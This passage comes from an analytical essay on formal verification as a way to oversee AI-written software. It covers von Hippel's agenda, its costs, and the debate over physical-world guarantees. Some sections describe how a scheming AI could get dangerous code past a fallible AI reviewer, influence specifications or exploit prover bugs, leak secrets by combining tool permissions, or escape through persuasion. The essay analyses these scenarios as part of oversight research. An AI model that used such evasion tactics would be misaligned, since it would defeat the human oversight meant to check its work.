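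Filecoin has all four properties only because it gave up penalising peers that deliver too little. Its developers said they rely on other defences in the application.

A counterexample may describe a situation that never arises in practice, so the researchers looked for sequences of events that lead to one. They ran simulations on the layouts of three Ethereum test networks. An attacker could block chosen topics and still keep a positive score, and in one simulation two attackers cut six peers off from outside messages in those topics. The attacker's score settled at a positive value that no longer changed between scoring rounds, so by induction the attack can go on forever. GossipSub's developers and the Ethereum Foundation agreed with the findings.

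### What the tests leave unproved

No theorem links the ACL2s model to the Go code. The tests cover only the cases somebody tried, and checking the data types in a record doesn't show that the model would have produced the same values.

This makes the refutations more trustworthy than the proofs. Anyone can try a counterexample on the Go code because it is a single case, but a theorem about every configuration applies to the Go code only if the code matches the model in infinitely many cases. The researchers already knew of differences in how the code and the model calculate scores.

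The property about identical records follows from the model's language, so proving it provides very little evidence about the Go code. A function in ACL2s always gives the same output for the same input, so the property was true as soon as ACL2s accepted the definition of the score. A Go function's output can also depend on a clock, or on a variable that another part of the program changes.

The assumption that messages never get lost doesn't affect the four properties, which concern only how GossipSub turns a peer's record into a score. It would matter for the question of whether GossipSub drops honest peers with bad connections. Kumar and colleagues expected their attacks to work on real networks but did not try them on one.

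Testing the real program directly avoids the semantic gap, because there is no separate model to get wrong. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes doing this with Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing. Users write a property, and the library checks whether it holds on inputs that the library generates. The results normally cover only those inputs. A model tied to the code by tests is a reasonable compromise, especially for finding bugs.

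### Compiler, chip and reactor

Source code is not the bottom layer either. A compiler turns it into machine instructions, a chip carries them out, and the chip may control something physical, such as a nuclear reactor. Dougherty and von Hippel point out that anyone writing a proof has to decide how far down to go. The theorem will have roughly this form:

For every possible behaviour e of the lower layers, if A(e), then S running on e satisfies φ.

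A stands for the assumptions about the compiler, the chip and the physical surroundings. If A is very weak, the theorem is strong, because it holds almost regardless of what the lower layers do. But the theorem may then be false, and so unprovable. Adding assumptions can make it provable, but A then becomes long, and people have to review it as carefully as they would review code.

Suppose a controller reads a reactor's temperature once a second and inserts the control rods when the reading reaches a threshold. φ requires that the temperature never exceed a certain limit. If A does not constrain the temperature, it could jump past the limit between two readings, so no controller satisfies φ. Suppose instead that, under A, the temperature rises by at most 5 degrees a second and stops rising within 2 seconds of the controller's signal. A threshold 15 degrees below the limit is then low enough,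 because the temperature can rise at most 5 degrees before the next reading and 10 more before the rods take effect.

The proof is short, but it assumes that the thermometer works and that both numbers are correct, and a nuclear engineer has to check the numbers. If the temperature can actually rise by 8 degrees a second, it may overshoot the limit by 9 degrees.

In *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* (2026), von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono use reactor controllers as an example of software that is comparatively easy to verify. They estimate that everyday programs such as Slack are a couple of orders of magnitude harder, partly because they depend on many outside services. This is consistent with the January post if "verifying the controller" means showing that it sends the right signal for each reading. Showing that the reactor stays cool is a different task, and much of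 its difficulty lies outside the software.

Dougherty and von Hippel write that making the statement more specific requires making it vastly longer. This is less true of the middle layers. If someone proves that the compiler is correct, the final theorem can link φ directly to the machine instructions without describing the programming language. Kumar and colleagues mention the CLI stack, a 1989 system whose developers verified everything from applications down to the processor's logic design. The bottom layer always needs a description, though, and that description can be wrong, like the account of Intel multiplication behind some of libcrux's proofs.

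### RowHammer

Sometimes nobody knows that the description is wrong. Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed cells. In a RowHammer attack, repeatedly accessing some cells disturbs their neighbours until bits flip. Dougherty and von Hippel suggest viewing RowHammer as an attack on people's understanding of the chip's semantics.

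Suppose the verified sorting program has stored the list 1, 2, 3, and one flipped bit turns the 2 into 1,026. The list is no longer in order. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply, because the chip's behavior didn't satisfy A.

Allowing any bit to flip at any time would make A true, but then almost nothing useful could be proved. A compromise is to assume that at most one bit flips in each block of memory, and to prove that an error-correcting code restores the flipped bit. That assumption fails if an attacker can flip more bits than the code can handle. People can add RowHammer to their models now that they know about it, but proofs about the older models could not have revealed it.

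### Guarantees about the physical world

Von Hippel writes in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* that people may want safety guarantees for tasks unrelated to writing code, and that formal methods may be of no use there. In a footnote he cites Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson was responding to researchers who hoped for much more from formal methods, such as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with proofs of safety.

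Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for AI systems in the physical world they can at best give guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

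Predicting whether a DNA sequence is harmful would be far harder. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if a machine came with a proof, its buyer would still have to confirm that the machine matched the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden backdoors.

Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers already work successfully with approximate models whose limits they know, and that many bridges have stood for hundreds of years. He said Lean could check that an AI's bridge design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could recheck the proof. He also noted that simulation isn't the only way to reason about a physical system. For example, conservation of energy limits the movement of an ideal weight on a spring for all time.

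This answers Dickson's phrase "short periods" well, and the reactor argument above has no time limit either. But it works because springs and well-designed controllers obey simple bounds, and nobody has a similar bound for how a new virus affects a human body.

Omohundro defends a more modest proposal for DNA synthesis than the one Dickson attacks. The machine would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, instead of predicting whether the sequence is harmful, and would erase its cryptographic keys if it sensed tampering. Proving this requires a physical model of the ways someone might tamper with the machine, but not a model of the human body. Experts would still have to decide which sequences to sign.

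Another commenter objected that the rules for bridges work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful AI adversaries, and concluded that people need proofs covering every attack available to a specified class of adversary. For RowHammer, he wants a formal model of the electrical effect and AI systems that rewrite programs so that they provably never access memory in a harmful pattern. That would be valuable, but an attacker who can run an unchecked program on the same machine could still cause the effect. The model might also leave out the next physical effect of this kind.

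Omohundro's most ambitious argument is that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The theorem shows only that whatever is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If the axioms omit some feature of a real chip, a property that depends on that feature may be true of the chip and still have no proof. If they wrongly state that memory cells never disturb each other, one can prove things that are false of the chip. The theorem can't show that the axioms describe the world correctly, which is the point in dispute.

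Choosing the level of detail is also difficult. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. Such a proof is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can bound their probability. Such a bound depends on measured failure rates, which may not hold once someone is trying to cause a failure.

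Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone must still show the model of the world is accurate enough. The difficulty depends on the model. Checking that a DNA machine verifies signatures is much easier than checking a model of human biology. So Omohundro's approach looks promising for devices designed around a simple rule, while Dickson is right about harms that depend on how bodies, minds or societies respond.

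### How far von Hippel goes

Von Hippel's claims for formal verification mainly concern auditing code. He and Dougherty say that when a proof needs specific assumptions about the layers below, making sure those assumptions are reasonable can be "extraordinarily difficult".

Von Hippel also doubts that one can, in general, find boundaries that make specification easy. A LessWrong commenter had suggested that it was possible and gave the example of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI. Von Hippel answered that the sandbox's specification would have ruled out all web access, since any access can have side effects, and that big AI companies would never have used it because they want to train their models to browse the web. This is a strong objection to sealed sandboxes but a weaker one to Omohundro's DNA machines, because a laboratory could probably do most of its work with signed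 sequences.

Von Hippel recommends Dickson's essay "for further discussion" in the footnote, but doesn't say which of its arguments he accepts. He also takes no position on Omohundro's proposals in these posts. He and Dougherty raise the problem of the reactor's temperature without suggesting how to model it, or how to decide when a proof has covered enough of the levels beneath the formal model.

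## What verification can do for AI-written software, and at what cost

Von Hippel's case for scalable formal oversight starts from the possibility that nobody will find a reliable way to align AI systems with what people want. People would then have very useful systems that they could not trust, and would need a way to audit the systems' work. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, he argues that formal methods can provide one, at least for code.

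One advantage is that the check does not depend on the model. A theorem prover checks a proof about the sorting program the same way whether a student or a scheming AI wrote it. If a second AI reviews the code instead and misses one dangerous program in a hundred, a malicious model can keep submitting versions until the reviewer misses one. A sound prover with the right φ would reject every dangerous version. However, an AI that helps write φ or finds a bug in the prover can still influence the result.

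Von Hippel also argues that AI greatly reduces the effort of producing proofs. Developers of automatic verification tools have mostly limited themselves to decidable questions, which an algorithm can always answer, because anything else required a person to write the proof. Although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, a particular program may have a short proof that it halts, and an AI can look for one. In his free time, he has used the AI system Aristotle to prove hard theorems in information theory, linear algebra and group theory. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI coding agent writing 7,800 lines of machine-checked proof in four days.

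The agenda also includes restricting what AI agents do while they work. A program called a runtime monitor can allow or block each action according to a formal policy. The policy has to cover combinations of tools, because an agent allowed to read files and open web pages can leak a secret by putting it in a web address, even though neither permission looks dangerous alone. Von Hippel wants a formal theory of when a set of tools gives an agent a new ability, such as communicating with other agents.

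### A pause, the weights or a box

In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel compares this approach, which he calls putting the AI in a box, with two others. One is an international agreement to pause AI development. He objects that people could still illegally use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that governments would keep training models in secret for fear that their rivals were doing the same. The other is to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it refuses harmful requests. He objects that the same skill can be used for good or harm. A bank's engineer and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into the bank's systems, and the criminal can claim to be the engineer.

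Recent developments support his premise about open models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote in June that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones. Schneier (2026) argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that companies' guardrails won't work in the long term, because models running on people's own computers won't have them.

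But this also counts against the box, because a criminal who uses an open-weight model to write a virus won't ask it for a safety proof. Von Hippel concedes that with open-weight models, the customer as well as the AI company has to agree to the extra expense. Against someone who refuses, verification helps only by making the software they attack harder to break into.

His objections are also weaker than they look. A pause could delay more capable models, even though it could not recall those that people have already downloaded. He compares secret training to nuclear proliferation, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which suggests that imperfect agreements can still achieve a lot. The bank example concerns requests from users, while much alignment research is about models that deceive people or cheat on tasks, which is bad whoever is asking. An AI company can work on the weights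 and the box at the same time.

### Dangers outside the proof

Von Hippel lists several dangers that scalable formal oversight does not address. Code can satisfy its specification φ and still cause harm that nobody thought to specify, or that nobody could specify. His example of harm that nobody could specify is a program containing information that damages people psychologically and spreads from person to person. A superintelligent AI might also escape by persuading someone to help it. He writes that if you don't know what the AI is using to get out, it is probably using you to carry out its decisions.

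Persuasion is an awkward problem for von Hippel's own proposals, because some of the tools he wants for specification elicitation would have AI systems ask people what they want, and whoever chooses the questions can influence the answers. An AI would have few chances to influence people if they only ran the finished program and never read anything the AI wrote.

In the letter, he adds that the approach won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because the harm comes from what the reader learns rather than from a program whose behaviour one could verify. He also excludes the social effects of profitable but risky uses, such as betting on house prices or combat operations in prediction markets. A stronger proof would only confirm that a betting program does what its owner intended.

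### How software proofs differ from mathematical ones

Most companies that build AI provers concentrate on mathematics and expect the skill to carry over to software. In their March post, von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono doubt that it will. A mathematical theorem is usually short and uses few definitions, but proving it can take deep expertise and ingenuity. In software verification, the proof steps are usually elementary, like the induction for the sorting program, but the statement has to include a formal version of the entire codebase. The sorting theorem fits on one line only because the program is tiny, while the theorems about GossipSub's score covered a model thousands of lines long.

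Von Hippel recalls one exception, from his work verifying a property of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. He had to prove that a certain quantity tends to zero. This was extremely hard in ACL2, which has no theory of irrational numbers.

Mathematicians can also build on standard results in Mathlib, but nearly every theorem about a program is new. The authors therefore doubt that the similar library the Lean FRO is developing for computer science will help much with real software.

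Software also keeps changing. Suppose the owner of the sorting program decides it should drop duplicates. The theorem that the output keeps every number, including repeats, is now false, and someone has to state and prove a new one. A programmer who changes the specification several times a day can't wait days for each proof, as a mathematician can for a proof that is needed only once.

In a footnote, the authors acknowledge, against their own argument, that mathematical proofs can evidently also become too long for an AI to keep track of easily. A machine-checked proof about the densest way to pack equal spheres, completed by the company Math Inc, took hundreds of thousands of lines. According to the *AI for Math* page of the Swiss university EPFL, the work on the eight-dimensional case combined human effort with an autoformalization system called Gauss.

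The counterpoint weakens the claim that software is uniquely difficult for an AI, but it doesn't change what people have to read. The sphere-packing theorem is short, so a mathematician can check that it is the right claim without reading the proof. The specifications behind the Signal proofs are far longer.

### How well AI verifies code

Results from *VeriBench-FTP* (2025), a set of 857 Lean theorems based on 140 programming problems, support the authors' doubts about mathematical training. Many AI provers were nearly perfect on MiniF2F, a standard mathematics benchmark. But Goedel-Prover V2-8B, a small specialised prover, proved only 39.56% of the VeriBench-FTP theorems, even with 32 attempts at each.

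This result supports the authors' conclusion more than their explanation. Most of the 140 problems are short exercises, so enormous statements can't account for the failures. The provers more likely failed because they had been trained on few theorems of this kind, which more training could fix.

How often AI systems succeed at writing verified code also depends on the programming language. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver for most proof steps, while a Lean proof usually needs more detail from its author. The success rate for automatic verification also rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

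For AI models released up to April 2026, passing tests remained much easier than producing proofs. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026) puts the gap at 75–95%.

Real code causes problems even before the proving starts. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, 2026), which von Hippel co-wrote, describes a project to turn property-based tests from GitHub into Lean theorems. Only 2,772 of the 11,039 tests (25%) became Lean specifications. This is better evidence for the authors' emphasis on the theorem statement, though it also reflects the limits of the AI agents that translated the tests.

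By October, AI had proved much more about software, as Claude's no-crash proofs and the con-leche kernel show. This doesn't settle whether training on mathematics is enough to produce software proofs, because Claude is a general model that has also learned from a lot of code.

### Who pays for a proof

The four authors imagine a programmer asking a manager for permission to use Noether Code, a fictional tool that proves its programs correct. An ordinary AI coding tool is easy to justify because it saves time immediately. Noether Code costs more because it has to generate proofs and repair programs that fail them, and its benefit is avoiding a vulnerability or an outage that might occur a year later. The manager, who runs a four-person startup and hopes it will still exist in a year, refuses the request.

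Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that, for most systems, bugs have cost less than proofs, partly because users bear some of the cost of the bugs. Kleppmann expects AI to make verification mainstream by changing this calculation. But even a cheap proof may not interest a company if the losses it prevents fall on other people.

Good tests can also be an alternative to proofs. In the newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty repeats a rule of thumb that property-based tests provide 80% of a proof's value for 20% of the effort.

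Verification tools are hard to sell to the people who build the software best suited to them. Voting systems and trading platforms have fairly clear requirements, such as that every trade goes through exactly once, and they rely on few outside services. But the experts who build them already have safety tools they like, so the authors compare selling to them to selling bread to bakers. The trading firm Jane Street fits this description. In a 2026 blog post about its use of formal methods, it said AI agents had reduced the work involved and increased the benefit, since checking AI-written code had become a more important bottleneck. Everyday apps, the remaining market, are a much larger one but are harder to specify.

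The authors hope to solve this by making verification save time. Their "pet theory" is that each AI agent on a project should receive a formal specification for its part and divide that specification into more detailed ones for other agents, until the specifications fully determine the code. The specifications would also serve as documentation that can't go out of date unnoticed, because the proof fails when the code no longer matches them. The theory is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

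### Benchify's changes of direction

Von Hippel has met some of these obstacles at his own company, Benchify. He and his co-founder, Juan Castaño, interviewed dozens of engineers and project managers before building it. He told Posner, in *This tool finds errors in code and suggests how to fix them*, that the user "literally doesn't have to know the words 'formal methods'". By then the founders had raised more than half a million dollars.

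Benchify's 2024 product reviewed code by writing a description of what the code was supposed to do, running the code on thousands of generated inputs, and reporting small examples of inputs on which it failed. This was closer to property-based testing than to proof.

The company then turned to repairing AI-generated code. Its new tool used a library of repair strategies instead of AI, and fixed problems such as missing brackets in about a second. It kept a repair only if a new analysis showed that the code had improved. Benchify explained that its review product had kept breaking because the AI-written test harnesses, the code that sets up and runs tests, were unreliable. Conversations with customers had also convinced the founders that the main bottleneck was generated code that broke.

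Von Hippel gave a broader reason in March, writing that Benchify had moved away from code review because everyday software has many layers and outside services, and because it is often unclear what would make it secure and correct. The two explanations are compatible, since a test harness has to simulate those services and detect failures.

There is less evidence of Benchify's later move to autoformalization. Von Hippel's letter calls it an autoformalization startup, and Galois' *About FVSpec* thanks the company for collaborating on that benchmark. But in April 2026 *Benchify*, the company's profile at its investor Y Combinator, still advertised instant repair of AI-generated code. The profile listed the company as active, with a team of four.

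### Livshits on casual coding

People who code casually with AI often describe a program in a few words and let the model fill in the rest. The computer scientist Benjamin Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum* (2026) that full verification is a poor fit for much of this work. To prove a messy real-world application correct, someone must first write a complete specification, which is often longer and harder to write than the application. Programmers who write code by hand work out what it should do as they go. People who only write a prompt skip that work, but they would have to do it to write a formal specification.

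Livshits also points out that a verified core still has to work with databases, caches and other people's libraries, which are often unverified. Livshits considers proving everything about "every trivial microservice" an unattainable ideal, and recommends stricter type systems, property-based tests and proofs for selected parts.

Von Hippel and his co-authors agree with Livshits that specification is the hardest part, and also consider fully specifying only the sensitive code. They differ from him mainly in ambition, since they want tools that can produce secure versions of all software, including games and note-taking apps. Claude's no-crash proofs needed little extra specification work, but they guarantee far less than full correctness. Livshits's objection still holds for a casual user who wants to know that an app does the right thing.

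### Whether the research helps misaligned agents

A reader of *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* asked whether the research could backfire by making misaligned agents better at coding, and therefore better at getting things done in general. Von Hippel replied that he shared this concern. His loose intuition was that AI would become superhuman at software engineering in less than two years anyway, and that it was unclear whether it would be any good at formal methods by then. He thought promoting formal methods would at least give people some possibility of control, but added that he might be "disastrously wrong".

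The reply's argument for promoting AI's skill at formal methods rests on the assumption that this skill might lag without a push. That looks less likely after the con-leche proof and the Lean bugs that OpenAI's models found, so the argument is weaker than it was.

The risk also varies across the parts of his agenda. Making provers harder to fool, or helping people write specifications, gives an agent little new ability. But he also calls for training models on formal proofs by reinforcement learning, and for giving AI systems formal tools to improve their reasoning. Either could make an agent more capable at unrelated tasks. The plan to make proofs worth producing has the same drawback, because it depends on making coding agents more productive.

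### His posts since July 2026

In *Your software should build itself*, published on July 25, von Hippel argued that the distinction between a program and the AI agent that builds it is outdated, and that the agent will become part of the program. This would make verification harder, because a proof covers only one version of a program. Either the AI would have to produce a new proof for every change, or someone would have to prove that the part of the program that approves changes never accepts a bad one.

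His later post *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* (2026) is about defending existing systems. He thinks a teenager with a few hundred dollars may soon be able to carry out attacks that until recently required a government. He claims that formal methods reduce some of the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking, not that they solve AI safety in general.

Good evidence supports the trend he describes. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An earlier study, also by RAND, had found no statistically significant benefit. Von Hippel's own experience is similar. In January, he tried to hack several targets with AI and failed. A newer model later found soundness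 bugs in several verification tools, though not in ACL2.

Von Hippel wants philanthropies to pay for the work, particularly for products whose makers have little incentive to secure them, such as industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals. His proposals in the post include an international fellowship and a scheme through which companies and cities could get three or four experts to secure one of their systems.

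Von Hippel's view of reusable specifications seems to have changed. In March, he and his co-authors called promises of libraries of reusable safety properties generally misleading. He now asks funders to pay for libraries of reusable specifications, which Miyazono, one of those co-authors, also advocates. The two positions are compatible if the libraries describe standard components with fixed interfaces. One of his examples is software transactional memory, a method for letting parts of a program share data safely.

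Von Hippel has bet that a false Lean proof will fool experts, but in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he and Thomas still want AI companies to train models that can verify software, because several safety ideas they support depend on that ability.

Von Hippel still thinks it would be "foolish" to pay for AI to generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs, because much of what those programs are meant to do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and tweets. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replied that recovering such requirements won't matter much in the long term. He argued that instead of replacing one controller in a nuclear plant, AI could redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. A proof about the whole plant would then expose mistakes in the specifications of its parts. This could work for new systems,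 but it doesn't help a hospital that has to keep its old software running in the meantime.
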